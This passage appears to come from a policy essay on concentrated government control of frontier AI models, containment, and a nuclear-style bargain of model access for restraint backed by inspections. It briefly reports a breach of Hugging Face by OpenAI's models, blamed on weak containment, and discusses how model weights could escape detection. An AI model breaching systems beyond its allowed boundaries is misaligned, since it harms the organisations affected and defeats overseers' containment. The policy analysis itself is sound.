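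Concentration is also dangerous because if one government controls most frontier models, one mistaken judgement can disable them everywhere, including for people defending hospitals and banks. The June order is a mild example. Other countries are also less likely to enforce limits they did not help set, especially if the country that set them keeps the best models for itself.

Concentration has not kept the leading companies from making mistakes either. Woodward and Rogoyski point to the Hugging Face breach by OpenAI's models and to a similar announcement by Meta in August. They blame the breach on weak containment and missing boundaries. More countries could help with this problem by testing frontier models independently and insisting on better containment, without building any such models themselves. Britain and the United States have already tested Kimi K3 together.

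#### Trading access for restraint

One possible compromise would follow the nuclear bargain, in which most countries gave up weapons in return for peaceful technology. An AI version might guarantee a country access to frontier models if it agreed not to train dangerous ones, accepted inspections and protected any weights it received. The UAE has agreed to part of this exchange, accepting security terms and limits on cooperation with China in return for chips. But those terms mostly keep American technology from reaching the wrong users and would not stop the UAE from developing a dangerous model of its own.

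Under a wider bargain, the suppliers would also have to commit to more. Countries that gave up training frontier models would depend more on Washington or Beijing, so they would have good reason to demand something like Chavez's rules in return, along with a say in deciding when a model is too dangerous to use. The United States has shown little interest in giving allies a say in that decision.

Inspectors could probably find the largest training sites. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 processors needs 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity, which is difficult to hide. Inspectors would have much more trouble finding a copied model, since one rack of processors can run it in an ordinary server room. A bargain that relied on inspections would therefore have to stop the weights of dangerous models from getting out.
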